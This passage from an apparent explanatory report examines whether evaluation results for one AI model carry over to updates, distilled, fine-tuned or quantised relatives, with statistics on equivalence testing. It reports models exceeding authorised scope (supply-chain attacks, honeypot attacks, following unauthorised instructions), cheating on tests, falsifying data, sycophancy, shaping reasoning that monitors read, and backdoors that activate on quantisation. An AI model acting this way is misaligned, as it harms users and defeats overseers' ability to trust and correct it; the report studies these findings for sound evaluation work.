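Evidence for all this usually comes from separate studies, and Reynolds argues that two well-supported results do not automatically support the conclusion people draw by combining them. His term for what has to be checked is projectibility, meaning whether a particular extension from observed to unobserved cases is justified. He recommends describing each study by five features and checking that they match wherever one study's conclusion becomes another's starting point. Heron's two studies might look like this:

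| | Full assessment of Heron | Comparison of Heron and Heron Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Coding agent without safeguards | Chat assistants |
| Cases | 40 practice networks | 1,400 written questions |
| Conditions | Command line, 50 million tokens | No tools, one reply |
| Outcome | Network taken over | Correct answer |
| Period | March | July |

Both studies are about "hacking ability", but they differ in every row. Each difference needs separate evidence that it doesn't weaken the argument, such as proof that written answers predict takeovers.

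Results can fail to combine even when all five features match. Suppose Heron and Heron Mini write working attack code equally often, and the same classifier catches 90% of that code across both models. The classifier could still catch 99% of Heron's code and only 81% of Heron Mini's, perhaps because it has rarely seen Heron Mini's style. Nineteen times as much attack code would then reach users of Heron Mini, so showing that Heron Mini is as safe as Heron requires the catch rate for each model as well as the average.

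Reynolds's paper is conceptual and its main examples are hypothetical, so it does not show how often such arguments fail. In the one real case it describes, companies advertised legal-research tools as free of invented content because the tools retrieve text from authoritative databases. But when Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, they found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

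Reynolds also distinguishes extending an argument from replacing it with a direct test. If the developer runs Heron Mini on the 40 practice networks, the developer no longer needs the written questions or the comparison, at least for that kind of attack. Direct testing is often the better choice when the developer has the resources for it. After an update, the developer needs to repeat only the parts of the argument that the update affects.

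### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A developer who finds no statistically significant difference between two models could still be wrong to report that they are the same. Suppose each model answers 200 independent questions, and Heron scores 50% and Heron Mini 52%. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is about 3.5 percentage points for each score and 5 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about −8 to +12 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes an increase of 10 points, which might matter a great deal.

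Small tests make this mistake likely. If Heron Mini were truly 5 points better, a comparison of this size would find a significant difference only about 17% of the time. Accepting "no significant difference" as evidence of similarity therefore rewards developers for testing less. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes the general point that a nonsignificant result can occur either because the things compared are equivalent or because the test was too weak to find a difference.

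The remedy is to require evidence that the models are similar. The developer first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will treat as no difference. It then assumes that the new model exceeds this margin and tests whether the data can reject that assumption. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test when only a change for the worse matters. For a dangerous capability, "worse" means a higher score, so the upper limit of the confidence interval for the change in score must be below the margin. An equivalence test also rules out a large change in the other direction. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between the negative and positive margins.

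Two models' scores may or may not differ significantly, and may or may not be shown equivalent, and all four combinations can occur. The examples below use an equivalence margin of 3 points, scores near 50%, and a different set of questions for each model.

| Questions per model | Observed increase | 95% interval, in points | Significant? | 3-point increase excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | −8 to +12 | No | No |
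| 3,400 | 0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 | No | Yes |
| 3,400 | 4 | +1.6 to +6.4 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 1.5 | +0.5 to +2.5 | Yes | Yes |

The result in the last row looks odd but is common in large studies. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. With a margin of 10 points, every model's scores in the two languages were equivalent, although four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

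A 10-point margin may be reasonable for comparing models on puzzles, but it would be very wide for a dangerous capability. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two limits that drug regulators place on the margin. It must usually preserve at least half of the established treatment's effect, and it must not exceed the smallest difference that matters to patients. Regulators want the narrower of the two, though researchers may still choose wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials.

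AI developers have a harder task, because a benchmark score has no fixed relation to harm. A defensible margin starts from the score at which the developer would no longer accept the risk. If Heron scores 40% and that score is 50%, the margin has to be well below 10 points. The developer must also set the margin before seeing the results, or it can choose one that the model passes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support. This helps readers with different standards, but a developer deciding on a release still needs to set its own margin in advance.

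A large drop in score also deserves attention. If Heron Mini scores 20 points below Heron, it may really be weaker. It may also be refusing, failing to follow the answer format, or doing badly on purpose, in which case the test no longer measures the same thing in both models.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the two models are truly equal, and the developer wants an 80% chance of excluding a 3-point increase, with at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is 3 points better. At scores near 50%, this takes about 3,400 independent questions per model. The calculation is

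*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *v* / (*m* − *t*)²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements, *v* is the variance of the difference on one question, *m* is the margin and *t* is the true increase. With different questions for each model, *v* is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because chance variation in the questions' difficulty affects both scores alike. If each answer is marked either right or wrong and the models have equal scores, *v* is the share of questions that only one model gets right.

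| Design | True increase | Questions needed to exclude a 3-point increase |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | None | 3,400 per model |
| Same questions, models differ on 20% | None | 1,400 |
| Same questions, models differ on 10% | None | 700 |
| Different questions for each model | 1 point | 7,700 per model |
| Same questions, models differ on 20% | 1 point | 3,100 |

Closely related models often agree on most questions, so this design is particularly good for comparing checkpoints. The last two rows show that a developer expecting a small real gain needs a much larger test, because the gain uses up part of the margin and the test must be precise enough to show that the gain is still smaller than the margin.

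*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons and asking each question several times. In its example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

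Collecting more answers cannot make up for having too few independent questions. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test tripled once he accounted for groups of questions about the same passage, as if the test had one-ninth as many questions. A hacking benchmark with 3,400 questions generated from 50 templates could have the same problem.

For long agent tasks, the main obstacle is sometimes a shortage of tasks rather than money. At about $10 per run, 3,400 runs of each of the two models would cost $68,000 in total, which a large developer could afford. But nobody has 3,400 independent tasks that take a human expert a full day. AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks has only six that last eight hours or more. Developers therefore compare models mostly on short questions and rely heavily on the assumption that the answers to these questions predict the risk.

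### Two checkpoints on one simulated network

AISI's results on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, show how little a few long runs can establish. The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.37, so a split at least this uneven would not be unusual if the checkpoints had the same chance of success.

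The runs also do not show that the checkpoints are alike. By one common method, the 95% interval for the change in the success rate extends from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to tell whether the underlying success rate doubled. From the same runs, a developer that wanted to claim similarity could truthfully report no significant difference, and a critic could truthfully report that the observed success rate had doubled.

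AISI describes the newer checkpoint's results as stronger, and this count is not AISI's only evidence. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one never finished it. But the earlier one might have finished it with a few more runs.

Small counts can also differ between reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, but AISI's results from May reported 3 of 10. With only 10 runs, one run changes the success rate by 10 percentage points.

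Evaluators would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. Ruling out a 10-point rise from 30% would take about 260 runs of each, if there were no true change. Even then, the result would apply only to this network. Evaluators can learn more from each run by recording how many of the 32 steps the model completed, because counting only finished attacks gives a run that stops at step 31 the same score as one that stops at step 2.

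### Small increases that add up

Larger tests do not stop small increases from adding up, as they did over Heron's five successors. If the developer allows each update to add as much as 2 points, five updates that each add 1.9 points could all pass a very precise test, and the final version would be 9.5 points higher than the original.

Medical researchers call the same process biocreep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care. Each new treatment is compared only with the previous one, so no single trial measures the full loss. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug.

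The equivalent for Heron is to compare every version with the last fully assessed one, so that a single allowance covers all the updates together. The developer has to keep that version's weights, scaffold and settings so that it can rerun them. It should also retest the old version with current methods from time to time. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a more capable model or from a better scaffold.

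Medical-device regulation in the United States shows how long a chain of comparisons can become. Under the 510(k) procedure, the Food and Drug Administration clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called its predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found a median of 33 ancestral predicates per mesh, over an average of seven generations. One mesh had 165. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a 2008 tumour test whose predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, which in turn relied on a 1995 test for illegal drugs. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that a new device can carry over its predicate's flaws, and cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled predicate.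 *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai and Mordaunt, 2021) adds that such chains can make it hard to work out how equivalence was established. As a chain grows, less of the original evidence applies to the device on sale, though a long chain does not show that the device is unsafe.

### What a short bridging test should contain

A bridging test is a small direct comparison that checks whether an earlier model's results still apply to a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a useful template for testing propensity. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He then compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, using questions about self-interest, acceptance of human oversight, and harmful requests.

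Kaplan first tested his method on cases where he knew the answer. In a null test, he sampled the same model twice and confirmed that the measured difference was close to zero. He also used known doses of the harmful training data to check that the test could detect a real change. Medical trials need this second check too. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that can't tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one may wrongly conclude that a new drug is no worse than the old one. Similarly, two models could look equally harmless in a weak scaffold because neither can do anything in it.

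Kaplan's most important result for bridging tests is that equivalence in one configuration does not guarantee it in another. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, one model's rate of acceptable answers about self-interest stayed within 3 points of the reference, as long as the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same weights did 30 points worse. A developer that tested only the default setting could have passed a demanding equivalence test and missed this change. The study covers two small models and changes that Kaplan made deliberately, so the size of the gap may not apply to a commercial model.

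For an update to Heron, a short bridging test could consist of the following steps.

1. Write down the margin for each measure, and decide what happens if the result is unclear. An unclear result should lead to more testing, since it is not evidence of similarity.
2. Run the new version and the last fully assessed version side by side, with the same tasks, scaffolds, budgets and scoring. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.
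3. Include the old version twice, as a null test, and add a version known to be worse. If the test cannot pick out the worse version, a finding of no difference means nothing.
4. Use the configurations in which the old version behaved worst, and others that the update is likely to affect. For a model that reasons, test with reasoning on and off.
5. Combine old questions with new ones. The old ones make versions comparable, while the new ones guard against a model that has been tuned to the test.
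6. Look at individual answers as well as averages.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends both kinds of question. For individual changes, it recommends a simple statistic, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. Suppose Heron's update newly complies with 30 out of 1,000 harmful requests and newly refuses 30 others. The average compliance rate stays the same, but the outcome changes for 6% of requests, and the 30 new failures could all concern attack code. Reynolds cites a real data set in which irrelevant text was added to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the average score changed by less than 1 point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly 7 points.

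Abbas and colleagues note that their statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type of answer stays the same. If both versions comply with a request but the new one gives better instructions, the statistic shows no change, so evaluators still have to score the answers.

### Separate comparisons for capability, propensity and safeguards

No single bridging test can cover everything, because each kind of evaluation needs a different configuration and counts a different change as worse.

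| | Configuration for both models | Change that counts as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Safeguards off, strongest scaffold, large budget | More dangerous tasks completed |
| Propensity | The product's own prompts, tools and run lengths | More harmful actions that nobody asked for |
| Safeguards | The product's safeguards on, with skilled attackers | More harmful requests that get through |

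Kaplan's models show that one of these can change without another. Training on correct medical advice made neither model detectably more self-interested, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points in one model and by 31 points in the other with reasoning off. A developer that checked only self-interest would have missed the drop in refusals. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, and his set of 35 harmful requests was too small to detect shifts of less than about 11 to 23 points.

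Rare behaviour is the hardest to compare. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% failure rate from a 0.9% one takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. If neither model fails in 1,000 trials, each could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3% by the rule of three, so the new model could fail thirty times as often as an old one whose true rate was 0.01%. A margin in percentage points is of little use for such low rates, and the developer has to decide how many failures it would accept across all its customers' runs.

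Small increases in different measures can also multiply into a larger one. Suppose Heron's safeguards let through 2% of requests for help with an attack, and Heron completes the attack for 30% of those, so 0.6% of requests succeed. If the figures for Heron Mini are 2.5% and 36%, then 0.9% succeed. A developer that judged the two tests separately might accept increases of half a percentage point and 6 points without considering that together they allow 50% more successful attacks.

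## How much closely related models differ in practice

Heron's developer could skip most of these comparisons if related models nearly always behaved alike. Results on real models suggest that related models often behave alike in some respects but not in others, and that how similar their behavior is depends a good deal on how they are related.

### Predicting capability from other models

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a forecasting method that Ruan and colleagues built on this pattern in 2024. They reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model, called principal components, which are weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the variation between models. An S-shaped curve converts these numbers into a predicted score on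 another task. The method predicted scores on complex tasks outside the original seven benchmarks more accurately than formulas based on training compute or model size.

With a single component *s*, the predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*)),

where *a* and *b* come from models that have already taken the test. Suppose *a* is −4 and *b* is 1. A model with *s* = 4 should score 50%, and one with *s* = 4.4 should score 60%. At the bottom of the curve, moving from *s* = 1 to *s* = 1.4 raises the prediction only from 5% to 7%. A small error in *s* therefore matters little for a model that can barely do the task and a lot for a successor that has reached the steep part.

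*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites similar work in which one component, a "general capability factor", explains most of the variation between models. Worst-case claims depend on the best models, but the paper notes that researchers have paid less attention to predicting these than to predicting average ones.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a regulator would want. It uses about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that only a small share of models exceed, given the compute used for their initial training. The paper fits this boundary on earlier models and checks it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the coverage error stayed below 2 percentage points. For example, if 95% of models should fall below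 the boundary, an error within that limit means that between 93% and 97% do. In mathematics the boundary kept moving up, so a limit fitted on old models would have been too low for new ones.

This is the strongest case for similar-model evidence. A developer that knows how much compute went into a model can roughly estimate the best performance to expect from such models, at least in fields where the boundary has been stable. The evidence is weaker for Heron Mini, which learned from a stronger model and might well be one of the few models above the boundary. Krakauer's preliminary analysis also found that the relationship between benchmarks can weaken from one generation to the next. All of this work forecasts what models can do and doesn't estimate how often they will do something nobody asked for.

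### Siblings from one generation

OpenAI has published enough about its GPT-6 family to compare the two questions directly. In September 2026 it added results for two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its report on Astra, along with results for GPT-5.6 Sol from the previous generation. One test plants a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task, in a set of extremely hard hacking problems. Another gives the model a browsing task and a simulated message board, where apparent fellow agents urge it to do things such as disclose private information.

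| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on finding flaws in browser software | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox targets broken, out of 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Attacked the honeypot | 59.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to contact agents on the message board | 84% | 26% | 0% | 27% |
| Followed the board's unauthorised instructions | 52% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

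The message-board rates count only runs in which the model found the board, and the honeypot test ran without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking.

GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in most runs, while GPT-6 Sol never did. OpenAI found no clear improvement in hacking ability between the two models, so a developer that compared only capability could have called them equivalent and missed the improvement in behavior. The developer would also have missed a change for the worse.

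The GPT-6 models, by contrast, all behaved alike on the honeypot despite large differences in ability. But they differed on the message board. Astra never followed the unauthorised instructions, so using its result to predict Sol's would have missed an 11% failure rate. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna attacked the honeypot in 19.7% of runs, a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

Even the ranking by capability depends on the configuration. On a benchmark of writing working exploits, GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used a similar number of output tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, by using many more tokens. Instructions can also shrink a difference in behaviour. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave both models its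 policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

OpenAI also used one of these relationships to skip its most demanding biology tests, which look for a Critical level of capability, on GPT-6 Luna. Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test at the High level, and GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below all four Critical thresholds. Luna would probably stay below them too, since Astra and GPT-6 Sol also did. But GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than Astra on two of the four Critical tests and worse on the other two, so a lower score on easier tests is only moderate evidence of a lower score on these.

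Evidence that a safeguard works may carry over between models least well. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work less well if the model can control what it writes there. When OpenAI told models to reason in a particular way, such as in alternating capitals, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 23.2%, for reasoning of similar length. GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7%. A monitor that had passed its tests on GPT-5.5 would need to be tested again on Astra, even if the two models' other scores were similar.

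### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Updates to a single product usually change a model less than a new generation does, and developers test them less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an update that went wrong. Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, all of them focused on personality and helpfulness.

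The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Reward signals score the model's responses during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-scoring responses more likely. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

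The updated model generally scored well on standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and went ahead with the release, which it completed on April 25.

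Users soon found that the model praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

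OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to expert impressions, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same episode, OpenAI also promised to change training and system prompts.

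Every component had passed on its own, which weakens the case for relying on results from a similar model. A developer could reasonably have argued from those results that the new version was acceptable, because the old version was acceptable and each change was an improvement. That argument fails because the changes interacted. The testers' unease was the best warning available, and under the EU Code it could count as one of the "other reasonable grounds" for rejecting a claim of similarity. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates for the two versions, so the size of the shift is unknown.

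### From GPT-5.4 to the Astra models

Some tendencies change little between versions. In AISI's hacking tests, a model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers while following stated rules, and AISI counts some rule violations as cheating. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If each model had about as many runs as GPT-5.4 (475), chance could easily explain these differences. Capability changed much more between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that scores on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks rose from 52.4% to 71.4%.

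A different AISI test showed a large change in behaviour one model later. It simulated difficult hacking evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's hacking classifiers.

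Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol belong to successive generations, so the comparison is weak evidence about near-identical checkpoints. It also measures willingness and skill together, because completing the attack can involve inventing contributors, winning a reviewer's trust and writing code that passes inspection, and a less able model might try and fail. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, and sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

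Two similar tests can rank related models in opposite orders, which makes it hard to predict one model's results from another's. OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's simulation both measure whether a model attacks something outside its assignment when a hacking problem is too hard. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the honeypot but worse in the simulation. The honeypot was part of the test's own infrastructure, whereas AISI's targets were on a simulated internet, and small differences like this can greatly affect results. In another set of AISI runs, published by OpenAI, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

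Astra's awareness of being tested adds to the uncertainty. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at OpenAI's "xhigh" reasoning setting, references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In AISI's tests, by contrast, Astra may have attacked more freely because it suspected a simulation.

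OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September it shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the attacks AISI had described, but this is unconfirmed. Judging by the name alone, GPT-6.1 Astra would have seemed similar enough to its predecessor for evaluators to rely on the earlier results. Without published rates for both models on the same tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the new model was worse or OpenAI had become stricter.

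When two models always pass a test, their success rates cannot rule out a large increase in capability from one to the other, so evaluators should also compare time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results on a simulated company network with much stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* adds that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so this result also comes from a close relative of the released model.

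### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

A customer who fine-tunes Heron to write better invoices may also change how it behaves on other tasks. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a small set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. A weaker effect appeared in an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

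The intent implied by the examples seems to have mattered. When the training data included a user who asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Training on two different data sets can produce the same coding habit but very different behaviour on other tasks, so it is hard to judge a fine-tuned model by the subject of its training data.

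Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical answers belong to the same line of work.

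These researchers chose data likely to cause trouble, so their rates can't be applied to the average customer's fine-tuning. But their findings make it unsafe to assume that the original model's propensity results still hold after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also weaken protections built into the weights. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

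### Compressed and distilled copies

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is meant to change a model as little as possible, and it usually preserves capability. Kurtic and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The models lost essentially no accuracy in an 8-bit floating-point format and 1–3% in an 8-bit integer format.

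Safety also mostly survives mild compression, but it can fail separately from capability. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that models stored at 4 bits largely kept the original's performance on measures such as fairness and privacy, while 3-bit versions became markedly less trustworthy. Ordinary benchmark scores were not enough to reveal the loss. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves normally at full precision and maliciously once a user quantises it. For Heron, a developer could reasonably carry over most capability results to an 8-bit copy, then rerun the refusal and behaviour tests at the precision customers will use.

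A distilled model is less closely related to its teacher, because it has its own weights and often a different starting point. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, close to the 79.8% of its much larger teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9%. Refusal behavior transferred less reliably. Zhou and colleagues found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that models distilled from R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they had started from.

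Unwanted traits can also pass to a student model through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student this way. The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. If Heron Mini started from the same base as Heron, its developer could not rule out inherited traits just by reading the training data.

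### One name, several systems

All these comparisons assume that evaluators know which models they are comparing, but they may not know this when a model runs on someone else's servers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from whether a safety claim is true. In the paper's terms, a model name is stable over a given period, region or group of customers if it always leads to the same configuration. A claim about a model is "bound" if the name is stable wherever people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be correct about the system somebody tested, but nobody can later tell which system that was.

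GPT-4o kept the same name before, during and after its faulty update in April 2025, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. If someone then failed to reproduce a result, the cause could have been a mistake in the original study, a difference in method or a change in the model.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a provider's own labels solve the problem. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names, always with the same prompt, settings and account. Each reply carried a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind it.

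| Model name | Replies with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the six names carry a date and supposedly refer to fixed versions, yet each returned far more than one fingerprint. OpenAI has not published exactly what a fingerprint means, and a new one might reflect only different hardware, so 37 or 223 fingerprints do not imply that many different behaviors. The experiment does show that outsiders cannot use the fingerprint to confirm that they are reaching the system that somebody evaluated. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field.

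Results may not carry over between hosts either, since a host can serve a compressed, distilled or even substituted model under the usual name.

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two remedies. The provider could run the model inside protected hardware that signs each reply with a key tied to particular weights and settings, making any change visible. This would be expensive and require the provider's cooperation. Alternatively, outsiders could regularly send the model test prompts and compare its answers with a stored profile. One method distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts, but detecting a small change within one version is harder, and a provider that recognised the prompts could tune the model to pass.

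### Capability, propensity and the cases that get published

Capability has been easier to predict than propensity. It tends to rise with compute, model size and each new generation, and to survive mild compression, so developers usually know which direction to expect. The jumps can still be large, as with Astra's 10 sandbox targets compared with 1 for its siblings. Propensity does not change in a consistent direction. Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its assignment on some tests and worse on others, and the GPT-4o update made one tendency worse while most scores looked fine. A plausible reason is that developers adjust rewards, instructions and safety training in every update, and these affect propensity more directly than capability.

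However, these cases are a poor guide to how often related models differ. The GPT-4o update is well documented because users complained, and the fine-tuning studies were designed to produce misbehaviour. People seldom report updates that changed nothing important. Differences can also be undercounted, because developers like to publish tests on which the new model improved, and a tendency that nobody measures can change without anyone noticing.

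The least selective evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who chose 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance to measure in GPT-5.4. The rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from the previous model. This is only one pair of models from one company, and many of the behaviours were minor. But it suggests that a developer who assumes a new version will misbehave as often as the old one is likely to be substantially wrong about many individual behaviours, even without a change as visible as the GPT-4o episode.
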